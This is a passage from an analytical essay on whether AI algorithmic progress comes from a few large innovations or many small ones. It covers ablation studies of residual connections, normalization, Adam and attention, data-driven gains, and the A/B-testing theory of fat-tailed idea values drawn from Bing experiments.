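The last column uses Amodei's guess that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year. If all the gains multiply, that rate allows at most 7.6 small gains a year, and only if a company finds nothing larger. In the bottom row, where small gains supply most of the progress, a company would find a 10× gain about once a decade. Amodei's description of these gains as happening every once in a while would be odd at that rate, since the leading companies had been training large language models for less than a decade. His description fits the first two rows better, where the rare 10× gains supply between a third and a half of the total.

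The gains may not multiply, though. In the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues, four refinements together delivered between 23% and 78% of the log gain expected if their individual gains had multiplied, depending on the measurement method. If 1.2× gains overlap that much, matching one 10× gain takes between 16 and 56 of them. A company could then find many more small improvements than the table allows and still progress at 4× a year.

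Even in the bottom row, each 10× idea is worth as much as a dozen small ones. Missing a 10× idea therefore loses a lot of progress even if small improvements account for most of the total, so their larger share would not show that strict screening is safe.

Amodei's three sizes also leave out what may be the largest changes. He puts reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, in a separate category called "shifting the paradigm". But his multipliers do include ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, which the usual measure of compute-equivalent gain ignores. He describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to American ones at lower cost, as an expected point on an existing trend, though he credits it with real innovations, mostly in engineering efficiency. His essay argued that DeepSeek's success was no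 reason to relax export controls on chips, so he had a motive to emphasise how steady progress was.

### Better data

Most of the small improvements may come from training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) points out that forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which means whatever compute doesn't explain. That remainder includes better data, which he thinks accounts for a large part of it.

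Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. It performs far better than Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, although he considers their architecture and training setup practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic text (text that other models write) about mathematics, code and test-style questions. Laboratories also pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of websites such as Amazon for models to practise on. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at about $1 billion each.

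Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, only experience in the field. Part of Qwen3's advantage also comes from a closer fit to the tests. He suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that nobody measures or needs.

Millidge's argument supports the many-small view only in part. An expert who writes a thousand good questions improves the model, but a laboratory has to screen methods, such as using a classifier to choose web pages, rather than individual questions. A few of those methods could account for most of the gain from data. Millidge also thinks that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact, and he names reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as the main one. If he is right, algorithms contributed less than people assume, but most of their contribution still came from a few ideas.

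In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho finds the point about synthetic data and distillation the strongest. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho is still "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up", because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and found very fast progress anyway. He does think that improvements in data explain progress in the year before his essay better than scale-dependent innovations do, since capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

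As a direct test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment much like it in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which is a poor way to compare datasets. At the largest scale, six years of better data gave a 12× gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

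Patel and Han also measured the two improvements together and found a gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15×. If the separate gains had multiplied to 44×, data would have accounted for 66% of the total on a log scale. Because they did not, data's share depends on which improvement is counted first, though it is at least half either way. If the new data comes first, its 12× is 92% of the log gain, and the new recipes add only 1.25×. If the recipes come first, the data adds about 4×, or 52% of the log gain.

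The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. They also argue that model research contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment at fixed compute can't detect. Because they swapped whole datasets, they could not tell how many separate ideas produced the 12× gain.

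### Dozens of untested techniques

Critics of the ablation studies also object that recent open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, combine dozens of techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. Examples include Muon, an optimizer that has begun to replace AdamW, and new forms of attention that use less memory. Many of these techniques appeared after 2023, the last year the team studied, so leaving them out mainly limits what the results can show about later progress.

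A long list of techniques could add up to very little or a great deal, depending on the size of each gain. Forty gains of 1.05× multiply to 7×, while forty of 1.1× multiply to 45×. Distinguishing a 1.05× gain from a 1.1× gain for each technique would take many precise experiments, and testing the techniques one at a time would still miss any overlap between their gains.

Testing whole recipes avoids this problem. Patel and Han's 3.7× gain comes from such a test, with recipes running from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The changes include a better optimizer setup, a new way to mark word positions, several changes to normalization and cleaner starting values for the parameters. Together they equal about seven gains of 1.2×, or two of 2×. That is consistent with steady, modest refinement within the Transformer era, but it is only about 1.24× a year, far below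 Amodei's 4×. The test may understate progress, because some of the techniques could help only in larger models or on longer texts, and OLMo-2 lacks some of the newer techniques on the critics' list.

### The gains of 2026

Recent evidence from the laboratories makes it harder to dismiss algorithmic progress as a by-product of larger budgets. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

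His figures also show that new models can be much more capable than earlier ones with about the same pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists several of his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. The Sonnet scores look like modest steps, while the jump to o1 looks more like the effect of one large change. But each score measures a whole model, so many ideas could have contributed in either case.

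Progress in pretraining has sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, using the loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

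Neither source shows how many ideas produced the gains, because Kaplan compares whole models and METR's trend line is also based on whole models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that laboratories calculate their yearly efficiency gains in a similar way, as a single compute-equivalent gain of the new model over last year's methods. The result would be the same whether one idea or a hundred produced the gain.

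Many small improvements can cause a sudden acceleration if they arrive together, so an acceleration need not come from one great idea. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the ordinary improvements it had accumulated and used much more compute. If so, the bend in METR's graph reflects when the model was released more than how large any discovery was.

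In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, suggests that a single idea may explain a different acceleration. On an index of capabilities, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The proposed cause is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may have benefited the two companies at different times. That training could not directly explain the bend in METR's graph, which shows results for models before that stage.

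A laboratory could test both explanations by reversing the changes in a recent model, first one at a time and then together. If gw is right about pretraining, no single reversal should lower performance much, but reversing all of them should lower it a great deal. If nostalgebraist is right about capabilities, removing the reinforcement learning alone should undo most of the gain.

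## What residual connections, Adam, normalization and attention each contributed

Researchers have tested residual connections, Adam, normalization and attention by removing or replacing each one. Removing any of them without a replacement can ruin a network's performance, but substituting the best known alternative often does much less harm.

| Innovation | Effect of removing it | Effect of replacing it |
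|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Deep networks train worse than shallower ones | Unclear, because the main alternative also routes information around layers |
| Normalization | Training breaks down | Almost none in Transformers |
| Adam | No training at all | Small with small batches of data, large with large batches |
| Attention | Words can't draw on other words | Small for classifying images, large for language if the alternative is an LSTM |

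### Residual connections

In principle, adding layers to a network should never make it fit its training data worse, because the extra layers could pass their input on unchanged while the rest copied the shallower network. Kaiming He and colleagues found that training did not reach this solution on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Throughout training, a plain network with 34 layers made more errors on the training images than one with 18 layers. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

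They then put residual connections in both networks, which added no parameters and almost no computation. The table gives the share of new images that each network misclassified.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Removing residual connections therefore raises the error rate by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers, but by only 0.06 points at 18. A laboratory that had tried the idea only on the 18-layer network would have seen almost no benefit. The team then trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of its residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

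The plain networks already had batch normalization, so these figures measure what residual connections add to a normalized network. Kaiming He and his colleagues thought vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades on its way back through the layers, were unlikely to have caused the problem, because normalization kept the gradients healthy. They left the cause to future research.

Residual connections turned out to have another function in Transformers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers. They proved that such a stack quickly makes every position in a sequence look the same. Each attention layer outputs weighted averages of all the positions, which makes the positions more alike. Similar positions then produce similar weights, so the next layer blends them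 even faster. If r₀ measures how much the positions differ at the start, the difference after L layers is at most

r_L ≤ k^((3^L − 1)/2) × r₀^(3^L)

where k depends on the network's weights and on the number of attention operations in each layer. When k is 1, the limit is cubed at every layer. A starting difference of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

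Residual connections prevent this by letting information bypass layers. With one attention operation per layer, a 12-layer stack without them has a single path from input to output, through all 12 layers. Residual connections raise the number of paths to 4,096, of which 79 pass through two layers or fewer. Dong and colleagues suggest that the short paths preserve the differences between positions. They found that feed-forward layers slow the collapse but layer normalization does nothing to stop it. Their theorem gives no estimate of how much accuracy a Transformer would lose without residual connections.

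The replacement value of residual connections is harder to establish. The closest alternative was the highway network, developed at nearly the same time, which also carries information around layers but controls the flow with adjustable gates. Comparing the two would show the value of leaving out the gates. Measuring the value of the shortcuts themselves requires a comparison with a network that has none. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2023 that made Transformers less reliant on residual connections, so they may not be strictly necessary.

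### Normalization

During training, each layer has to adapt to inputs that keep shifting as the earlier layers change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, argued that this slows training, because it forces researchers to use small steps and choose the starting parameters carefully. Their solution was to subtract the batch average μ from each input x and divide by the standard deviation σ:

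x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the normalization where that helps.

Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalization layers to one of the best image classifiers of the time, which then reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. The saving in compute was smaller, because each step needs more compute with batch normalization. But the 14-fold reduction in steps is far larger than the gains of less than 2× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for changes to normalization in a small Transformer. One reason is that Ioffe and Szegedy's baseline had no normalization layers, while Gundlach and colleagues compared one way of normalizing with another.

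Six years later, Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, built residual networks without these layers. Their best model classified 86.5% of ImageNet images correctly, a record for networks trained without extra data. They first worked out what batch normalization does for a network, then reproduced the benefits by other means. They scaled down the output of each residual block, adjusted the weights to keep signals from drifting away from zero, and added regularization (methods that discourage overfitting). These steps matched batch normalization with batches of 1,024 images but fell behind at 4,096, so the team limited the size of each gradient relative to the weights it would change.

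"High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization" reports that one of its smaller models matched EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier, and trained up to 8.7 times as fast. The two models also differ in other parts of their design, so the speedup doesn't measure the benefit of removing normalization. The result does show that a model can reach top results without normalization, although replacing it took several new components.

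Zhu and colleagues found a much simpler replacement for Transformers. They noticed that layer normalization leaves most values nearly in proportion but squashes the extreme ones, so a plot of outputs against inputs forms an S-shaped curve. They replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies a curve of that shape directly:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned number that sets the scale. Unlike normalization, the formula needs no averages or standard deviations.

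Their tests on a Vision Transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, include both removal and replacement.

| In place of layer normalization | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Learned scaling only | Training fails after reaching 61.0% |
| SkipInit (2020) | 74.1% |
| Fixup (2019) | 77.2% |
| Layer normalization kept | 82.3% |
| σReparam (2023) | 82.5% |
| DyT (2025) | 82.8% |

Normalization appears indispensable in the first row, but its replacement value depends on which alternatives researchers know about. Layer normalization outperformed Fixup and SkipInit, which rely on careful starting parameters, by at least 5 percentage points. It had no such advantage over σReparam, which controls the weights throughout training.

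DyT also worked in language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. After training on 200 billion tokens, the two largest models had the same loss with DyT as with normalization, and the two smallest had a loss 0.01 higher with DyT. At every size, the average score on 15 benchmarks was the same with either method. In speed tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, DyT cut the time for a training pass by 8%. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a related function, Derf, outperforms both DyT and the usual normalization layers on images, speech and DNA sequences.

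With DyT, the language models needed an extra learned scale and a carefully chosen starting value for α, with smaller values for wider models. In preliminary tests, DyT also worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in classic residual networks, so what works in a Transformer may not work in older designs.

### Adam

The basic version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. A rate that suits one parameter may be far too large or too small for another. Adam avoids this by setting each step from its two running averages, which Kingma and Ba update from the gradient g at step t:

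m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The method corrects this by dividing m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t, and then changes the parameter θ by

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

where the hats mark the corrected averages and α is now the learning rate. With the recommended settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step has a size of almost exactly α, whatever the size of the gradient. Without the correction, it would be about 3.2 times as large.

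Adam combined features of AdaGrad, which works well when most gradients are zero, and RMSProp, which works well when the distribution of gradients changes during training. In one of the original experiments, on handwritten digits, Adam learned about as fast as SGD with momentum (a version of SGD that averages recent gradients), and both beat AdaGrad. In another, on film reviews, Adam learned about as fast as AdaGrad, which easily beat SGD. Adam only matched the better of the older methods in these two tests, but users did not have to know in advance which one that would be.

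Adam seemed essential for training Transformers, and earlier researchers had reported that SGD could not train them as language models. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which it could. They trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both Adam and SGD. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

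| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

SGD's perplexity was only 7% higher than Adam's with the smallest batches, but more than twice Adam's with the largest. Careful tuning therefore nearly closes the gap only when batches are small. In longer runs with batches of 8 or 16 sequences, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

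Every run in the table used the same amount of text, so the runs with the largest batches took only a sixteenth as many steps as those with the smallest. Srećković and colleagues explain the result with a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. A larger batch averages out more noise, so the sign is right more often and the average step goes further in the right direction. Suppose the true gradient is a twentieth of the size of the noise in a single example. By their formula, the average step is 16% of its maximum with a batch of 16, 31% with 64 and 89% with 1,024. The average SGD step is the same for every batch size, so taking fewer steps hurts SGD more.

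Adam's replacement value thus depends on how a laboratory trains its models. Large batches let the laboratory divide each step among many chips and finish sooner. If each method uses its own best batch size in the table, the gap in perplexity is only 2.56 (28.20 for Adam and 30.76 for SGD), but SGD needs four times as many steps, which must run one after another. A compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it omits most of Adam's advantage in training time.

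Adam matters less for some other networks. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their residual networks with SGD, and later research found that AdamW performs about as well as SGD on a common residual network. In language models, even the newer optimizer Muon only partly replaces AdamW. Srećković and colleagues note that most current versions of Muon still use AdamW for certain parameters, including those in the normalization layers.

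### Attention

Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length limited performance. They let the system search the original sentence for the relevant parts each time it predicted a word. On English-to-French translation, it performed about as well as the best phrase-based system, an older type that translates short groups of words.

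That system added attention to a recurrent network. The Transformer dropped the recurrence and relied on attention alone to move information between positions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the length of each query. Softmax ensures that each position's weights are positive and add up to 1. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for English to German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best. BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

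Removing attention from a Transformer would greatly reduce its performance because all the other components process each position separately. Without attention, a language model would have to predict the next word from the current word alone.

How hard attention is to replace depends on the task. In language, the LSTM needs many times more compute to match a Transformer, but the Transformer also adds residual connections and normalization, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Two language models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, use full attention in only about a quarter of their layers. The rest are more efficient layers that are closer to recurrent networks. Most attention layers in a language model may therefore be replaceable, even if a few are still hard to do without.

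In image classification, the alternative to attention is convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on ImageNet. With ordinary layer normalization, the convolutional network ConvNeXt reached 83.7% accuracy at its "Base" size and 84.3% at "Large", while the Vision Transformer, which uses attention, reached 82.3% and 83.1%. For this task, attention appears to be no better than convolution, or slightly worse. But each network had its own training procedure, and that can change accuracy by more than one or two points.

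### How much of the credit belongs to the training recipe

A training recipe is the way researchers train a network, including the optimizer, the length of training and any changes to the data. New network designs often come with new recipes, so researchers who compare a new network with an older one may credit the design for gains that came from the recipe.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the design of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and changed only the training recipe. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.3% to 80.4%. Part of the gain came from longer training, with 600 passes over the images instead of 90. But a shorter recipe reached 78.1% with 100 passes over smaller images. If compute is proportional to the number of pixels processed, that recipe used about 40% less than the original.

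"ResNet Strikes Back" compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an attention-based network of about the same size. The researchers developed the best training recipe they could for each network, with the same number of passes over the data and the same batch size, and then tried both recipes on both networks.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
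| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 each beat the other when both are trained with the winner's own recipe, so using the same recipe for both doesn't make the comparison fair. A better test gives each network its best recipe, and DeiT-S then leads by 0.5 points. The originally published figures were 79.8% for DeiT-S and 75.3% for ResNet-50, a lead of 4.5 points. Crediting attention with that whole lead would overstate its value about ninefold. The advantage may be somewhat larger on other images, since DeiT-S led by 1.3 points on a second test set.

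Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, improved a 200-layer residual network one step at a time, raising its accuracy from 79.0% to 83.4%. Changes in training added 3.2 of the 4.4 points, and two small changes to the design added the rest. The largest single step added 1.5 points, so this progress came from many modest improvements, as Hanson would expect. However, every version already had residual connections, so the experiment didn't test how important they were.

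The order of the steps affected how useful each one seemed. Training for longer lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and it helped only after the team added more regularization. The largest gain came from reducing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with no other regularization, but raised it by 0.5 points with three other methods in place. A lab that tested longer training and lower weight decay separately would have rejected both.

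### Dividing credit among components that depend on each other

The same problem arises with the four innovations, because the value of each depends on the others. Brock and colleagues explain that batch normalization makes very deep networks trainable by shrinking the signals inside residual blocks, so that early in training most of the signal takes the shortcut. This benefit requires residual connections. Attention also needs them to avoid the collapse that Dong and colleagues proved. Adam's advantage is partly tied to normalization. Srećković and colleagues cite an experiment that closed most of the gap with full Adam by using Adam-style steps only for the normalization layers and the final layer.

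Removal values therefore can't serve as shares of the credit. If removing any one of four components makes a network fail, each component's removal value equals the network's entire performance, and the four values add up to 400% of it.

Adding the components one at a time gives shares of the gain that sum to 100%, but the shares depend on the order in which the components are added. For example, in the first experiment by He and colleagues, going from a plain 18-layer network to a 34-layer network with residual connections cut the error by 2.91 points, from 27.94% to 25.03%. Both the extra layers and the residual connections produced this gain.

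| Order of the changes | Credit to extra layers | Credit to residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layers first | −0.60 points | 3.51 points |
| Residual connections first | 2.85 points | 0.06 points |
| Average of both orders | 1.13 points | 1.79 points |

Residual connections account for either 121% or 2% of the gain, depending on which of the two changes comes first. Both figures are valid because almost all of the gain comes from combining the changes.

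The last row shows the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It averages what a component adds over every possible order, which here gives residual connections 61% of the credit. The method is fair in that no component benefits from its place in the order, but it is still a convention for splitting a joint gain. The shares would change if the experiment used 152 layers, or if batch normalization counted as a third change. Applying the method to all four innovations would require 16 versions of the network. Half of them would need a substitute for Adam, and the choice of substitute would affect every share.

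This limits what any ranking of innovations can show about how concentrated progress has been. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer accounts for 72% of the log gain, but no experiment can establish a single correct way to divide that share among its components. Progress looks more concentrated if the Transformer is counted as one idea than if it is counted as three or four.

A laboratory deciding whether to test an idea needs to know the idea's replacement value, but doesn't need to settle these shares. Replacement value changes over time. In 2015, the alternatives to batch normalization were careful starting parameters and small steps, and batch normalization cut the number of training steps 14-fold. Competitive image networks without normalization followed in 2021, and DyT in 2025. The replacement value of normalization in a Transformer is now close to zero, but a laboratory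 that rejected normalization in 2015 would have waited years for an equally good substitute.

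## The case for testing many ideas cheaply and avoiding misses

A laboratory can reduce its risk of rejecting an idea like normalization by testing more of its ideas, but on a fixed budget each test is then less precise. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) showed in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that the better choice depends on α, the tail index of the ideas' values. Many small tests are better when α is below 3, and a few large ones can be better when it is above 3. They studied changes to a search engine, not neural networks, but theirs is the most complete argument for running many small tests.

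### Dividing a fixed budget among uncertain ideas

An A/B test randomly assigns users to either the current version of a product or a changed version and compares the results. In the model, a company has a list of ideas and a fixed number of users, N. Each idea has a true quality Δ, the improvement it would make, which is negative if the idea would do harm. The company doesn't know Δ, but it knows from past tests how quality is distributed among ideas of this kind, and this distribution is called the prior.

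Testing an idea on n users gives an estimate that is right on average, with random error of variance σ²/n. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many users. The company divides its N users among the ideas, runs all the tests at once and then decides which ideas to adopt. Its payoff is the total true quality of the ideas it adopts.

The company should adopt every idea whose posterior mean is positive. The posterior mean is the idea's expected quality given both the prior and the test result, and it can differ a great deal from the raw estimate. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give an example in which quality follows a bell curve. A firm with 1,000 business units expects an average idea to cut revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise σ is 30. The posterior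 mean is then

θ × estimate + (1 − θ) × (−5), where θ = 25/(25 + 900/n).

If the firm tests an idea on 9 units, θ is 0.2, and the estimate must exceed 20% for the posterior mean to be positive. With 100 units, an estimate of 1.8% is enough.

Let f(n) be the expected payoff from testing one idea on n users and then following this rule. If the average idea is harmful, the company won't adopt an idea without testing it, so f(0) = 0. How to divide the users among ideas then depends only on the shape of f. The company should concentrate its users on fewer ideas if doubling the size of a test more than doubles f, and spread them over more ideas if it less than doubles f.

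### Why the dividing line is a tail index of 3

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of the same paper, explains the result with a rough calculation. Suppose a company runs small tests and adopts an idea only if its estimate is at least 5 standard errors above the average. Luck alone almost never produces such a result. An idea with a true quality at least 7 standard errors above the average will nearly always pass, because it fails only if its estimate is more than 2 standard errors too low, which happens about 2% of the time. The test therefore finds almost all the value from ideas above the cut-off x = 7σ/√n.

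For a heavy-tailed prior, the density of ideas at quality δ falls like δ^(−(α+1)). The value above the cut-off is then proportional to

∫ δ × δ^(−(α+1)) dδ, taken from x to infinity, which equals x^(−(α−1))/(α−1).

Since x is proportional to 1/√n, this gives

f(n) ∝ n^((α−1)/2).

Now suppose the company splits its N users equally among k ideas, so that each test gets N/k of them. The total value it finds is proportional to

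k × (N/k)^((α−1)/2), and therefore to k^((3−α)/2).

The exponent is positive when α is below 3 and negative when α is above 3.

| Tail index α | Value found by one test with four times the users | Total value from ten times as many ideas on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1× | 7.9× |
| 1.5 | 1.4× | 5.6× |
| 2 | 2× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 4× | 1× |
| 4 | 8× | 0.3× |

The middle column shows where the 3 comes from. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error, so the test can detect ideas half as large. At α = 3, the ideas above the lower cut-off hold exactly four times as much value, so value per user stays the same. With a heavier tail, most of the value was already in ideas the smaller test could detect, while with a lighter tail most of it is in modest ideas that only a more precise test can detect.

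The full theorem replaces the fixed bar of 5 standard errors with the best possible bar, which rises slowly as tests shrink. Apart from that slow change, the value of one more user in a small test of n users is proportional to n^((α−3)/2). As n approaches zero, this value rises without limit if α is below 3 and falls to zero if α is above 3. The proof requires Pareto-like tails on both sides, an α above 1, and ideas that do harm on average.

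The result for thin tails matches a 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that a little information is usually worth nothing because it is too weak to change a decision. But their assumptions ruled out heavy tails. When a few ideas are enormously valuable, even a very noisy test can change the decision.

The threshold of 3 applies only when each test is small. In a large test, extra users mostly help determine whether ideas with almost no value are slightly good or slightly bad, and mistakes about those ideas do little harm. Azevedo and colleagues prove that the value of another user then falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of users in the test, regardless of the tail's shape. A company whose tests are all very precise should therefore test more ideas, even if α is 4.

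Even a test with millions of users is small if its standard error is large compared with the differences between ideas. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with about 20 million users. The test's standard error is about 0.022 percentage points, roughly seven times the scale of the fitted prior, 0.003, which measures how much ordinary ideas differ.

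### The Bing experiments

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 of an initial 1,505 Bing experiments. The average experiment had 19.4 million users and ran for about 11 days. Their main measure was the success rate, the share of a user's searches in which the user found what they wanted. Microsoft staff valued a 1% improvement in this rate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of the changes did almost nothing. The middle half of the measured effects on the success rate spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest was 1.525%, 24 standard deviations above the mean. That one experiment accounts for about 40% of the variance of all the results.

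The measured effects include noise, so the team fitted a model that separates noise from true quality. They assumed that quality follows a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails can be made heavier or lighter to fit the data, and estimated its tail index for six measures.

| Measure | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.15 |
| Short-run measure 1 | 1.22 |
| Short-run measure 2 | 0.84 |
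| Short-run measure 3 | 1.32 |
| Long-run measure 1 | 4.0 |
| Long-run measure 2 | 3.8 |

The four short-run measures describe how users behave during a search, and all are far below 3. One is below 1, where the average is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. The long-run measures, which describe how much people use Bing over time, are above 3, so the theorem would favour large tests for them.

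Bing's engineers considered the long-run measures more important, and used the short-run ones for most decisions only because long-run effects are so hard to detect. The same difficulty makes the two high estimates of α doubtful. For the first long-run measure, the average standard error and the standard deviation of the results are both 0.158%, so nearly all the variation between experiments could be noise. The data therefore can't show whether the ideas that greatly improve the success rate also greatly increase long-run use, or whether effects on long-run use have a heavy tail at all.

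A few technical faults could also make a thin tail look heavy by creating false outliers. For example, if a test redirects only the users who see the new version, that version loads more slowly and appears worse than it is. The team dropped experiments that showed signs of such faults, including any with an unexpected imbalance between the two groups of users. They also limited the study to similar parts of Bing, because if engineers could tell in advance that some ideas were more promising than others, pooling the two kinds would give a misleading prior for both.

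### Dropping the filter before the test

Using their estimated prior for the success rate, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a test on 1 million users captures 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. The rough formula gives a similar figure of (1/20)^0.075, or about 80%. If Bing had twenty times as many ideas of the same quality, testing twenty ideas on 1 million users each would therefore find about 15 times as much value as testing one idea on 20 million.

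The team's own proposal was more modest. They estimated that if Bing tested 20% more ideas with the same total number of users, the gains from its experiments would rise by 18.5%. Bing already had a possible source of extra ideas. In some areas, human judges evaluated changes before any user saw them and rejected about 20%. The judges' ratings seemed to predict results with real users poorly, so the rejected ideas were probably about as good as the others. The team concluded that Bing could test them at almost no extra cost by dropping the filter.

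This step bears most directly on screening, but it has the weakest evidence. The 20% is anecdotal, and the finding about the judges comes from what the team calls a preliminary analysis of one area. If the judges had been good at spotting poor ideas, the extra tests would have gone mostly to ideas that weren't worth testing. A heavy tail increases the loss from a miss, but it doesn't show that a particular filter causes many misses. Bing would need to test some of the rejected ideas to find out how many good ones its filter misses.

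The estimates changed somewhat after the 2018 draft, but the conclusion stayed the same. The 2019 overview's example uses a tail index α of 1.31 instead of 1.15, which Azevedo and colleagues describe as close to their main estimate for Bing. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later draft in which 20% more ideas would raise productivity by 17.05%. These changes are consistent with the formula k^((3−α)/2), which gives a gain from 20% more ideas of 18.4% at α = 1.15 and 16.7% at α = 1.31. In the same later draft, the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of Bing's past gains. The published abstract still recommends trying more ideas if the tail is very heavy, but it says simple changes "could increase" productivity, where the first draft had "could dramatically increase".

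Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the Bing result to other settings, especially smaller and newer products, and advise others to estimate the tail from their own records. The newsletter nevertheless tells marketers that the conclusion is "likely to be very similar" for businesses much smaller than Bing. It also misreports the result as a 17% improvement in conversion, the share of visitors who become customers. The 17% is an increase in the total gain from experiments, which is a much smaller change to the product itself.

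Other large companies may resemble Bing, since the 2019 overview cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. Whether machine learning researchers should also test many ideas in small experiments depends on how heavy-tailed the effects of their ideas are, and on whether a small experiment is just a noisier version of a large one, as assumed in the model.

### Testing freely does not mean adopting freely

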